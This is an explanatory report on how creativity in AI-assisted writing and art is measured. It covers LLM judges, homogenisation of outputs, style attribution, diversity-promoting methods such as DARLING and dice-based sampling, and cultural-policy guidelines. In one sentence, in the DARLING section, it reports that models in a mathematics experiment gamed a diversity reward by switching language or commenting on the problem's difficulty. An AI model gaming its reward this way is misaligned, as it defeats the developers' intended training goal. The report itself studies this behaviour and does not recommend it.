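Psychologists have long used the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking to assess how people come up with ideas. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to judge finished stories. Eight fiction writers, scriptwriters, and teachers or students of creative writing proposed 126 measures, which the researchers reduced to 14 yes-or-no questions. The questions include whether the ending feels "natural and earned", whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate, and whether it avoids clichés. A story's score is the number of questions it passes.

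Ten other experts then applied the test to 48 stories, with three experts judging each. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 9 per cent for ChatGPT's and 30 per cent for Claude's.

Those pass rates are out of date because the models are from 2023, but the test's design is still useful. The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their total scores had a correlation of 0.69, so the total is more trustworthy than any single answer. The test probably favours one kind of fiction, because the people who proposed the measures had a *New Yorker* story in front of them while they refined their ideas.

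### Can a language model do the judging?

Chakrabarty and colleagues also gave the questions to three language models, whose answers barely correlated with the experts'. Later AI judges have done better, but how much better depends on the stories being judged.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, each with a known human preference. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a collection of pairs meant to test more subjective preferences, such as those about style and emotional effect. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 526 pairs from the same collection. Guessing would identify the preferred text in half of the pairs.

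| Study | Judge | Agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | Best general model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% |
| *LitBench* | Models trained on readers' choices | 78% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Average of 14 general models | 53.9% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Best model trained on preferences (English pairs) | 81.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of newer general models | 57.8% |

Training a judge on people's choices clearly helps, but the judge then reflects the taste of whoever made those choices. If a developer uses it to train a writing model, it may narrow the model's writing in the same way that average taste narrows the output of image generators.

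Swapping the order of two stories often changes an AI model's verdict on them. When Chen and colleagues did this, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 46 per cent of the pairs. But this can't be the main reason for the models' low agreement with people, because Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on only 10.6 per cent of pairs and still agreed with people just 55.9 per cent of the time.

Scores out of five can be even less informative than choices between two stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent language models. In the study, 115 people and one model, Llama 3.3, rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities without being told who or what had written them.

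People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama gave every AI story a 5, whichever model had written it. For the human stories, the rank correlation between Llama's scores and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 would mean they ranked the stories in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship.

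Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so a preference for AI writing in general is a better description. The correlations also make Llama look somewhat worse than it is, because each story had only about two human ratings on average, and no judge could closely match scores that noisy.

A model judge can also fail to recognise creative work. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a plot counted as creative only if the judge rated it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. By that standard, the judge recognised only 2 per cent of the creative plots. A model's "4 out of 5" therefore has no fixed meaning, and a company that reports such a score should also report how the same judge scored human work.

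Llama also tended to give lower scores to stories whose wording was less predictable to it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which used 1,389 very short stories, found little evidence that this preference comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The training made models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. Using a base model as the judge may therefore not help much.

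*CreativityPrism* (2025) is more careful. Of the 14 story questions, it keeps only those on which experts agreed at least moderately and a model judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human judge. The evaluation therefore leaves out whatever experts disagree on, which may include some of a story's most interesting qualities.

Model judges can also affect legal claims. The near-maximum scores for imitation in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* come from a model that assesses text on 13 measures. The model's instructions include legal definitions and break the main question into smaller ones. This makes the answers easier to check, but a court might still disagree with them.

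### Why a high average score can hide sameness

An average rating can't reveal sameness because each score depends on only one work. Suppose ten writers each produce a different lighthouse story, with ratings from 5 to 8. If they all replace their stories with close copies of the best one, the average rises to 8, but the number of different ideas falls from ten to effectively one. Asking whether a story avoids clichés helps detect this only if the shared plot is already a cliché outside the group.

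The raters may also reward something other than novelty. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) compared stories of about five sentences that people and models wrote using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The models' stories were less novel, diverse and surprising by automatic measures, but non-experts and model judges rated them as more creative. These raters tended to give higher ratings to stories with more complex language. Experts' ratings agreed better with the automatic measures.

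Automatic measures of a single story don't solve the problem either. Tutone and colleagues tested the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a story consists of phrases already found in a huge collection of web text. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was only 0.07. A story with entirely new phrasing can still have a dull plot, and several stories can tell the same plot in new phrases.

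An evaluation of homogenisation therefore needs a measure of group-level diversity as well as the ratings. Evaluators could also show each reader ten stories by different users of the same tool and ask how many different ideas the stories contain.

### Asking the users

Researchers who test creativity tools mostly ask about the experience of using them. Of the 173 evaluations that Cox and colleagues reviewed, 90 per cent measured users' experience, 54 per cent measured the quality of the work, and 15 per cent measured benefits to users, such as learning or well-being. Fifty evaluations used all or part of the Creativity Support Index.

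*Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index* (Cherry and Latulipe, 2014) presents the final version of this survey, which covers six factors: exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. Users rate their agreement with two statements about each factor on a ten-point scale. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of factors, they choose the one that matters more for the task.

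The choices determine the weights. If $s_k$ is the sum of a user's two ratings for factor $k$, and $c_k$ is the number of times they chose that factor, the score out of 100 is

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k c_k s_k$$

Suppose a novelist working alone gives a chatbot the following ratings.

| Factor | Ratings, out of 20 | Times chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| Expressiveness | 16 | 4 | 64 |
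| Results worth effort | 17 | 3 | 51 |
| Enjoyment | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Immersion | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Collaboration | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 253, so the score is about 84. The low rating for collaboration doesn't lower the chatbot's score, because the novelist never chose that factor. This is sensible, since a tool for solitary work shouldn't lose points for being bad at group work.

None of the 12 statements covers whether the work resembles other people's or sounds like the user. A tool could raise its score by making work more alike. One statement is that it was easy to explore many different ideas. People covered more categories of ideas with ChatGPT than with the card deck, but the group's ideas were more alike. The survey predates today's chatbots, and Cox and colleagues call for validated measures designed for generative AI. A later version adds questions about communicating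 with and controlling an AI partner, but only two of the 173 evaluations used it.

### Comparing a picture with an artist's work

A style descriptor is an embedding meant to represent how a picture looks rather than what it shows. Ordinary image embeddings tend to place two lighthouses close together even if one is a watercolour and the other a woodcut. Somepalli and colleagues developed a descriptor called CSD in 2024 to avoid this. CSD uses contrastive learning, which moves pictures with the same style label closer together and pushes others apart (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, *StyleProtect*, 2025). An evaluator can compute the cosine similarity between a generated picture and an artist's known works.

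Like any similarity score, the result needs a null comparison. Suppose a generated lighthouse scores 0.70 against the works of our illustrator who uses heavy black line. A picture from the same request without her name scores 0.45, so adding her name moved the picture towards her style. But if the first picture also scores 0.69 against the works of an old woodcut artist, the tool may have captured a tradition that both artists belong to rather than anything particular to her.

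A descriptor also can't show where a model learned a style. It would give the same score to a picture by a human imitator or by a model that had never trained on the artist's work.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution tries to answer that question by estimating how much each training example contributed to an output. The ideal test trains the model twice, once with the example and once without it. If $L_{\text{with}}(y)$ and $L_{\text{without}}(y)$ measure how badly the two models predict the output $y$, the influence of example $z$ is

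$$I(z, y) = L_{\text{without}}(y) - L_{\text{with}}(y)$$

A positive result means the example made the model better at producing that output. Retraining a large model for each of a billion pictures would take too much computation, so researchers approximate the result, for instance by calculating how training on each example would change the weights. These approximations can be poor for large networks.

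Even the ideal test can mislead when it removes one picture at a time. If the training data contain five copies of the illustrator's best-known lighthouse picture, each copy gets a score near zero because removing it changes almost nothing, even though removing all five might change the output a great deal. Her style may also come from hundreds of pictures, each with an effect too small to measure. An evaluator who wants to know what her work contributed should therefore test the effect of removing her whole portfolio at once.

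Another method, which needs less computation, searches the training data for the pictures most similar to the output. It is useful for finding near-copies, but it doesn't show whether a training picture influenced the output. A generated picture of a lighthouse will look like a training picture of the same lighthouse even if the model learned nothing from that picture.

### Looking inside an image model

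Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a model compute. Tang and colleagues used it to look for style in the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They combined five everyday subjects with the names of 30 artists in prompts such as "a dog in the style of Claude Monet", and measured how strongly each layer responded to the subject and to the artist's name.

Layers around the middle of the network responded more strongly to the artists' names than to the subjects. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared each layer's activity with the CSD descriptor of the finished picture. They then used the four layers with the largest difference between style and subject to design small protective changes to artworks, an approach related to Glaze.

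A strong response doesn't prove that a layer produces the style. Monet's name is also associated with ponds and water lilies, so some of the response may be to those subjects. In their work on concept erasure, Zhang, Zhang and Liu replaced layers one at a time, which is a better test of cause. Their results suggested that most of the layers contribute, rather than a few. The two results are compatible, since a few layers can respond most strongly while many others contribute.

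A test for an author's style in a language model would need the same two steps. Researchers would first look for internal activity that appears when the model writes in that style, whatever the subject. They would then suppress that activity and check whether the style disappears while the meaning stays.

Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University have studied how diffusion models make new pictures. A model that learned its training task perfectly would only reproduce pictures from its training data. Kamb and Ganguli argue that simple image models avoid this because they estimate the noise in each small patch from the pixels nearby, using the same rule wherever the patch lies. Neighbouring patches can therefore develop towards pieces of different training pictures, producing a mosaic that matches no single original. This also helps explain why generated hands can have extra fingers,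 because the pixels near one finger provide little information about how many others there are.

The theory fits small convolutional networks best. It fits less well for models with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect one another. The large commercial generators have these layers. If those generators work in a similar way, a picture could take its black line from one illustrator and its layout from many other people, so naming a single source would be misleading.

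### What each test needs

| Test | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Expert or model ratings | Outputs, and human work for comparison |
| Group-level diversity | Outputs from many users, and similar work made without the tool |
| Idiolect Erasure Rate | Texts before and after rewriting, and other writing by the same people |
| Judging the process | Usage logs, with drafts and accepted suggestions |
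| Creativity Support Index | Users willing to answer the survey |
| Style descriptor | Outputs, the artist's works and works by similar artists |
| Training-data attribution | Training data, and usually the model's weights |
| Study of layers | Model weights |
| Comparison of training stages | Outputs from each version of the model, or the weights to generate them |

Outsiders can run tests on almost any tool if the tests need only its outputs, though they have to recruit their own users to measure diversity. The company normally holds the usage logs, which may contain private drafts, so users should have to agree before anyone else reads them. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study its layers, but they can't trace a picture to an artist's work unless the developer also gives them access to the training data.

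## What reduces sameness and keeps a user's own style?

Developers can train a model to give more varied answers, and users can get more variety by asking for several ideas and picking one at random. People's work also becomes more varied when they have a reason to stand out, or when a person plans the story instead of the AI. Keeping a user's own style is harder. People feel more ownership of AI suggestions that match a sample of their writing. Editing an AI draft by hand moves it towards the user's style, but the edited text is still closer to the AI's style when measured by computer.

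### Rewarding a model for being different

Preference tuning usually rewards each answer for its quality alone, so a model gains nothing from having a second good idea. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, propose a training method called DARLING that changes this. The model writes eight answers to the same request, and a reward model scores each one for quality. A second program, trained on human judgements, decides for every pair of answers whether they mean the same thing. If $q_i$ is an answer's quality and $d_i$ is the share of the other answers that differ from it, the reward is

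$$r_i = q_i \times d_i$$

Suppose a model writes four lighthouse stories, two of them about the keeper's ghost.

| Story | Quality | Share of others that differ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper's ghost (each of two) | 6 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Missing ship | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A muddled story about a talking lamp | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If only quality counts, the average is 4.75 and the ghost stories' likelihood increases most. With DARLING, the average is 3.75 and the missing ship's likelihood increases most. The talking lamp becomes less likely under both systems because its originality doesn't make up for its low quality.

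Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Meta's Llama on 10,000 requests people had sent to a chatbot. They counted how many different answers each model gave when asked the same thing repeatedly, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the models' creative writing. The writing scores are Elo ratings, so a higher number means more wins.

| Model | Training | Different answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
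| Llama 8B | None added | 5.28 | 636 |
| | Quality only | 2.08 | 659 |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| Llama 70B | None added | 2.95 | 737 |
| | Quality only | 2.31 | 1,261 |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 1,531 |

Training for quality alone reduced the smaller model's variety by more than half, while DARLING preserved it and produced better writing. Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training, so it finds better answers. The only sign of a drawback was on a set of hard requests, where the smaller model's win rate was 31.1 per cent with DARLING and 33.9 per cent with quality-only training, a difference that could be due to chance.

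DARLING's gain in variety may be somewhat overstated, because it was trained on a measure of sameness close to the one used to test it. The programs behind both measures learned from the same human judgements. The writing scores also come from a model judge.

One example shows both the benefit and a possible drawback of DARLING. A user asked for the name of one shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but it added a long explanation each time despite the request.

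The definition of "different" matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues rewarded new four-word sequences instead of new meanings, the smaller model gave only 3.59 different answers. In a separate mathematics experiment, models earned the same reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

A model's output can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are already more varied than the texts they are meant to match, and that further training can correct either too much or too little variety. Developers therefore need a human baseline to aim for.

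### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change what they ask for. Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for much of the sameness, designed a technique called verbalized sampling to get around it. The user asks for several answers together with their probabilities. Here is a version of their prompt for the lighthouse writers:

> Suggest five plots for a short story set in a lighthouse. Next to each one, write how probable it is that you would come up with it. Leave out anything with a probability of 0.10 or more.

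The idea is that each kind of request has its own most typical response. For a single joke, that is a very common joke, while for several jokes with probabilities it is a spread of jokes, which may resemble the spread the model learned in pre-training. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states' names appear in a large collection of training text. When the researchers simply asked for a state, the answers were repeatedly California and Texas.

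Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary requests on poems, stories and jokes, and scores from human evaluators rose by 25.7 per cent. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and lowering the probability limit increased diversity further. The main drawback is that quality falls if the user asks for too many answers at once.

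A writer can probably leave out the probabilities, since they may add little to a request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, and sometimes worse. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried. They suspect this is partly because they chose the length of the lists carefully and collected up to 512 answers per request, far more than earlier studies.

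### Letting dice choose

Geng and colleagues' own method, named after Japanese machines that dispense random toys, leaves the choice between ideas to a random number generator. For a lighthouse story, it would work like this:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape the story, such as the period, the main character and the ending.
2. It lists several options for the first decision, and the random number generator picks one.
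3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, and the generator picks again.
4. When every decision has an answer, the model proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

Five decisions with six options each allow 7,776 combinations, and early choices lead to options that the model might never have listed otherwise. For example, a story set in 1790 could be about smugglers, while one set in 2090 could be about whether anyone still needs a lighthouse.

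In open-ended chat, with 256 answers per request from Opus 4.8, the dice method produced 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary requests. The researchers counted only answers that scored above 95 per cent of the average quality of ordinary ones, so nonsense couldn't inflate the result. About 55 answers from the dice method were as varied as 256 from lists. When asked for a horror story about a flat in Singapore, the dice method produced several stories that addressed the reader as "you", while every other method produced only third-person stories.

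The method also improves as models get better at following instructions, whereas ordinary answers often become less varied. It works even when the model always picks its most probable token, so it suits recent models that don't let users change the temperature. Each answer takes more computation, though, because the model lists options at every step.

Using dice to choose a plot also makes writers much less likely to end up with the same one, although they may not like the one they get. With lists, even if ten writers' lists contain some unusual plots, many of the writers might choose the same plot because it appeals to them most. These studies measured the variety of everything the model produced, but a writer uses only one or two ideas.

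### Showing users which ideas are common

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a tool meant to show writers how common their ideas are. It generates 12 answers to the user's request and plots their embeddings on a two-dimensional map, with a yellow zone where they cluster. Users can add their own draft to see where it falls.

A slider then lets them ask for text further from the crowd. For each possible next token, the software takes the score that a larger model gives it and subtracts part of the score from a smaller one:

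$$\ell = \ell_{\text{large}} - \lambda\, \ell_{\text{small}}$$

The slider sets $\lambda$, from 0 to 1.5. Subtracting the smaller model's score penalises words that are probable under both models, which are often the obvious ones. The tool also penalises phrases that recur in the 12 answers and blocks words that are very improbable under the larger model. The block is essential, because with neither it nor the phrase penalty, the output was gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the larger model, rose from 4.5 to about 54,000.

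Khan and Wester report that the strong setting ($\lambda = 1.2$) increased semantic diversity by 85 to 167 per cent, depending on the task. This measures how far the new texts are from the centre of the model's usual answers, so a tool that moved everybody to the same unusual place would also score well. The figure that matters for group-level diversity is the average distance between the new texts, which for creative writing rose only from 0.40 to 0.49, or about 23 per cent. The texts also drifted somewhat from the request.

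Sixteen regular AI users then rated texts from four versions of the system without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, the strong setting scored higher than ordinary output on usefulness (3.60 against 3.10) and coherence (3.92 against 3.48). Its lead on originality was not statistically significant. Each person saw only one text per version for each task, so some of the differences could come from the particular texts rather than the versions.

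The map itself was less successful. Before the researchers explained it, only four of the 16 people understood that the yellow zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. People who misread it that way might move towards common answers, though clearer labels could fix this. Some participants clearly wanted to avoid common answers, and one asked, "Why would I write a story that 500 other people already did!" But the study didn't test whether seeing the map changes what people write.

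### Paying people to be original

Most experiments on homogenisation don't reward people for being different, but *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, by Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan, reports two randomised trials that did. Jo and Raghavan published their hypotheses and planned main analyses in advance. In the first trial, 200 people wrote a short story. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group had to use a chatbot at least once and could use it as much as they liked. Within each half, some people could earn a bonus for being more original than the others, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

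The originality bonus made camera pitches by people with the chatbot more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. The results for stories mostly pointed the same way but were not statistically significant, perhaps because that trial was half the size. The bonus did not make AI-assisted work as varied as unassisted work in either trial.

The originality bonus seems to have worked by reducing how much AI text people kept. Most people in both trials asked for at least one complete draft. In the pitch trial, the typical participant with the quality bonus took 87 per cent of their three-word sequences from the chatbot, compared with 67 per cent for those with the originality bonus. In the story trial, people with the originality bonus spent up to 50 per cent longer writing prompts, with no matching gain in variety. Jo and Raghavan conclude that most of the variety came from people's own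 edits. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation because they randomly assigned the bonuses, not the amount of editing.

The originality bonus also modestly lowered technical quality, as scored by a language model. Lower quality doesn't explain the extra variety, because the pitches were still more varied when the researchers compared only those with the same score. Some of the effect may come from competition in general, because at most the top 25 per cent could earn the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. A writing contest that rewards originality would involve competition anyway, but a teacher who adds "originality" to a marking scheme without ranking the students might see less of a change.

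The chatbot's first drafts of stories were much more alike in wording than stories people wrote without its help, but this difference almost vanished after people edited the drafts. On most of the embedding measures, which also capture plot and style, the edited stories were still more alike than the unassisted ones.

### Where in the process a person helps most

When a person does only part of the work, it matters which part. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, by Chenyi Li, Haoyu Hu and colleagues, divides story writing into six steps: plan, write, review, revise, then review and revise again. Whoever does each step sees the result of the previous one. The researchers compared stories made entirely by people, stories made entirely by GPT-4 Turbo, and stories in which people did one kind of step and the AI did the rest. 333 people contributed to the stories, and another 227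 rated them.

The raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 for creativity on a seven-point scale and the all-human stories 4.35. But the all-human stories were far more varied. The average distance between stories from the same prompt was 0.53 for the all-human stories and 0.19 for the all-AI stories. The next table gives this distance for the final versions of the mixed stories.

| What people did | Diversity |
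|---|---|
| Revised | 0.40 |
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewed | 0.21 |

People who only reviewed the story added almost nothing to its variety, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from all-AI work. They could suggest changes, but the AI controlled how their suggestions were used. Reviewers also enjoyed the work less than people who wrote the first draft.

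First drafts were about equally varied whether a person had planned them or written them, but the AI's revisions removed more of the variety from the drafts that people had written. This is probably because the AI mostly paraphrased and added detail, which leaves a plot intact, while people more often cut or transformed parts of the story. An unusual plan can therefore survive an AI rewrite better than unusual prose.

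This helps explain why people in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment who wrote up the AI's ideas produced varied work. They wrote the final versions, whereas the AI revised these drafts twice more.

The researchers recommend planning as the best role for a person because revising, although it raised variety more, lowered creativity. The evidence that revising lowered creativity is weak. Stories that people revised scored 4.54 for creativity, compared with 5.33 for stories they reviewed, but no difference between the four roles was statistically significant, and each role had at most 24 complete stories. Revising also involved people at two steps and planning at only one, so the higher variety score for revising partly reflects more human work.

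The researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a low temperature with a fixed random seed, which probably made its stories more alike. In a repeat with a higher temperature and new seeds, the AI's stories were more varied, but still less varied than people's.

### Fitting suggestions to the user's style

Style personalisation, unlike the remedies so far, aims to make a text sound like its author. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested a simple form of it with 176 people. Half of them supplied a short sample of their writing. GPT-4o described the sample's style in five characteristics, including tone, formality and sentence structure, and the tool added this description to its instructions. The tool then offered one sentence at a time, in grey, only when the writer asked.

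Each participant wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a writing-coach persona using the same model. After each task, they rated how much the text felt like their own on a seven-point scale.

| Comparison | Feeling of ownership | Share of text from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal with AI, against email without | −1.03 points | +31 percentage points |
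| Cover letter with "Emma", against email without | −0.85 points | +28 percentage points |
| Personalised suggestions, against ordinary ones | +0.43 points | +5 percentage points |

The AI reduced the effort people reported by about 0.9 points. Personalisation didn't change effort or the quality of the text, but it restored a little under half of the lost sense of ownership. The first two comparisons are less reliable because they involve different kinds of writing, and a formal proposal might feel less personal than an email even without AI.

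The personalisation result comes from random assignment, but only the personalised group had to supply a writing sample. People may feel more attached to text from a tool they have put some work into, which could have affected the result. The researchers could have ruled this out by asking everyone for a sample and using only half of the samples.

The study also measured how people felt about the text, not how closely it matched their style. A description in five characteristics can capture that someone writes formally, but it may well miss the small habits with commas and common words that identify an author. Personalised suggestions led people to accept more AI text and feel better about it. That is a success if the suggestions matched their style well, but if the match was poor, people may have lost more of their voice and noticed it less.

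### Editing an AI draft by hand

Many people let AI write a draft and then try to make it sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Connor Baumler and colleagues tested how well this works. Their 81 participants chose writing tasks for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They did some of the tasks without AI. For the rest, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it. The researchers compared styles with LUAR, the encoder that Malik and Awan used to identify bloggers.

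Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards the participants' own writing and 0.41 away from the AI's. It also moved each draft closer to its editor's style than to other people's. For example, one participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and others introduced British spellings, removed dashes or added religious phrases to a eulogy.

The edited texts were still much closer in style to AI writing than to the participants' own writing. They were less alike across participants than the unedited drafts, but more alike than the texts written without AI. Participants had evidently changed what they noticed and left many other features of the AI's style in place.

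On average, the participants themselves rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings of individual texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). When asked how they would prefer to do this kind of writing in future, 58 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone and three to use the AI's text unedited.

One explanation is that people miss habits they don't know to look for. They have heard that AI uses a lot of dashes, so they delete the dashes but leave the sentence rhythms. Another is that LUAR measures habits that people don't consider part of their style. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the edited texts, because each person's unassisted writing was for different tasks, and someone's apology may not sound much like their wedding vows. Testing whether friends or relatives can pick out the person's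 writing could help settle the question.

If someone is happy with their vows and their family recognises them in the words, a low LUAR score does little harm. A low score matters more when very many people edit drafts from the same model, because their texts then share the parts they leave unchanged.

### Which remedy helps with which harm?

| Remedy | Who can use it | Group-level diversity | The user's own voice |
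|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Developers | More varied model answers | Not tested |
| Lists, verbalized sampling or dice | Users and tool makers | More varied model answers | Not tested |
| Map and slider | Tool makers | Somewhat more varied model answers | Not tested |
| Bonus for originality | Teachers, editors, contest organisers | More varied finished pitches | Not tested for individuals |
| Person plans, AI writes | Users | More varied finished stories | Not tested |
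| Person edits last | Users | More varied than raw AI text | Partly restored |
| Style personalisation | Tool makers | Not tested | Stronger feeling of ownership, style not measured |

Tests of the first three remedies have so far shown only that they can make a model's answers more varied. Users might still pick the familiar answers, which would undo some of the gain. The trials of incentives and of people's roles measured finished work, so they are better evidence of what readers would get. But the effects of incentives and roles depend on people doing more of the work themselves, which many AI users are trying to avoid.

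Methods that reduce sameness can still fail to preserve a user's voice. An AI that writes a story chooses nearly all the words, even if a person or a roll of the dice decided the plot.

Personalising the prose doesn't make the plots more varied. It could make them more alike, because people accept more suggestions when the suggestions sound like their own writing. Similarly, image generators tuned to each viewer's taste may still give different viewers similar images.

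Editing by hand is the only remedy here with evidence that it both reduces sameness and preserves a writer's style, but it does each only partly. A writer who cares about plot and voice would probably do best to plan the story without the AI and rewrite the final draft in their own words, using the AI only in between. Some evidence supports planning alone and some supports rewriting, but none of these studies tested the two together, and some writers may find that this approach saves them little time.

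## What do existing guidelines require?

Existing guidelines require very little of AI creativity tools. International bodies mostly give advice to governments, which are free to ignore it. Some of this advice warns of homogenisation but includes no way to measure it, and hardly any of it covers users who lose their individual style. The most concrete proposals concern artists whose work companies use to train AI, and some of the clearest binding terms are in a union contract.

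### Rules, aspirations and disclosure duties

A rule requires or forbids an action clearly enough for an outsider to detect a breach. "The tool must refuse any request that names a living illustrator" is a rule, because anyone can type in a name and see whether the tool refuses. "Developers should promote diverse forms of expression" is an aspiration. Few people would disagree with it, but no test could show that a company had failed to meet it. A disclosure duty requires someone to reveal a fact, such as the use of AI in a novel or the contents of a training set, but doesn't require them to change what they do.

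A strict rule may bind very few people. A magazine's ban on AI text applies only to writers who want to be published in it, while a treaty can commit whole countries to a vague goal such as respect for diversity.

### UNESCO's advice to governments

The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Seven of its paragraphs are about culture. They encourage governments to study how automatic translation, voice assistants and similar software affect "the nuances of human language and expression", partly because dialects and endangered languages could disappear if people use them less. The Recommendation also says governments should press technology companies to offer diverse cultural works and make local work easier to find through recommendation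 systems, and should assess how AI affects the owners of works used in training.

This is related to homogenisation but mostly doesn't address it. If a recommendation system showed readers all ten lighthouse stories equally often, the stories would still share their plots. A dialect also belongs to a whole community, so a government could protect every dialect in the country without helping a novelist whose long sentences an assistant has split up.

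The Recommendation is not binding. According to the Polish National Commission for UNESCO, governments adapt it to their own circumstances but must report at set intervals on how they have carried it out. In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, Alexandra Xanthaki (2025), an independent expert and the UN Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, criticises the Recommendation's passage on discrimination for lacking concrete measures or a monitoring mechanism. Both accounts can be true, because governments report on themselves and can choose what to leave out.

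UNESCO addressed the problem more directly in later work. The *Report of the Independent Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Culture* (2025) lists aesthetic homogenisation among AI's risks, along with biased algorithms and insecure work. UNESCO launched the report in September 2025 at a conference on cultural policy, according to NEMO's *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*. The experts' advice is still general. They want governments to include culture in national AI strategies, protect linguistic diversity and teach people about AI, according to a UNESCO article republished by the Chinese broadcaster CRI (2026).

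Many governments would struggle to tell whether their culture was becoming less varied. In February 2026, UNESCO published a monitoring report on more than 120 countries. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) focuses mainly on the report's warning about creators' incomes. Inter Press Service reports that only 48 per cent of the countries surveyed have a system for tracking what digital culture people consume. Even those systems would not measure how similar the works are to one another.

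### Competition law as a remedy

The Council of Europe's *Guidelines given the latest technological developments, such as AI* (2024) are also optional. A working group of experts and government representatives drafted them for the Council's member states, which include most European countries. They accompany a binding treaty on AI, but that treaty sets out general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

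The working group warns that AI trained on global data may dilute local cultures. To protect cultural diversity, it mainly recommends that governments use competition law to stop a few companies from dominating AI. It also says they should keep the supply of culture diverse, partly through recommendation systems.

More competition might lower prices and give small publishers a better chance, but there is little reason to expect it to add much variety. Wenger and Kenett found models from rival companies almost as alike as versions of a single company's model, so a country with twenty chatbot companies could still get the same story from all of them. Competition would help more if some companies competed on variety, as Black Forest Labs did when it advertised an image model without the usual "AI look".

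The working group wants governments to make sure that copyright owners can exercise their rights when companies train AI on their works. It leaves policymakers to decide whether training on protected work without permission should count as infringement.

### Penalties without a test

Xanthaki proposes much stronger measures in her 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, for which she received 86 questionnaire responses. She calls for penalties for developing AI tools without proper regard for cultural diversity, as well as impact assessments, independent oversight and a complaints procedure. She argues that AI models reproduce the average patterns in their training data, which favours the most common styles and marginalises regional, Indigenous and non-Western ones.

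Her recommendations don't bind governments. But she argues that most of them follow from a duty governments already have under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty that protects everyone's right to take part in cultural life.

Deciding whom to penalise is difficult. Xanthaki asks for culturally diverse development teams as a minimum, which an inspector could check. But a diverse team could still train its model on the same data as everyone else and tune it to the same average taste.

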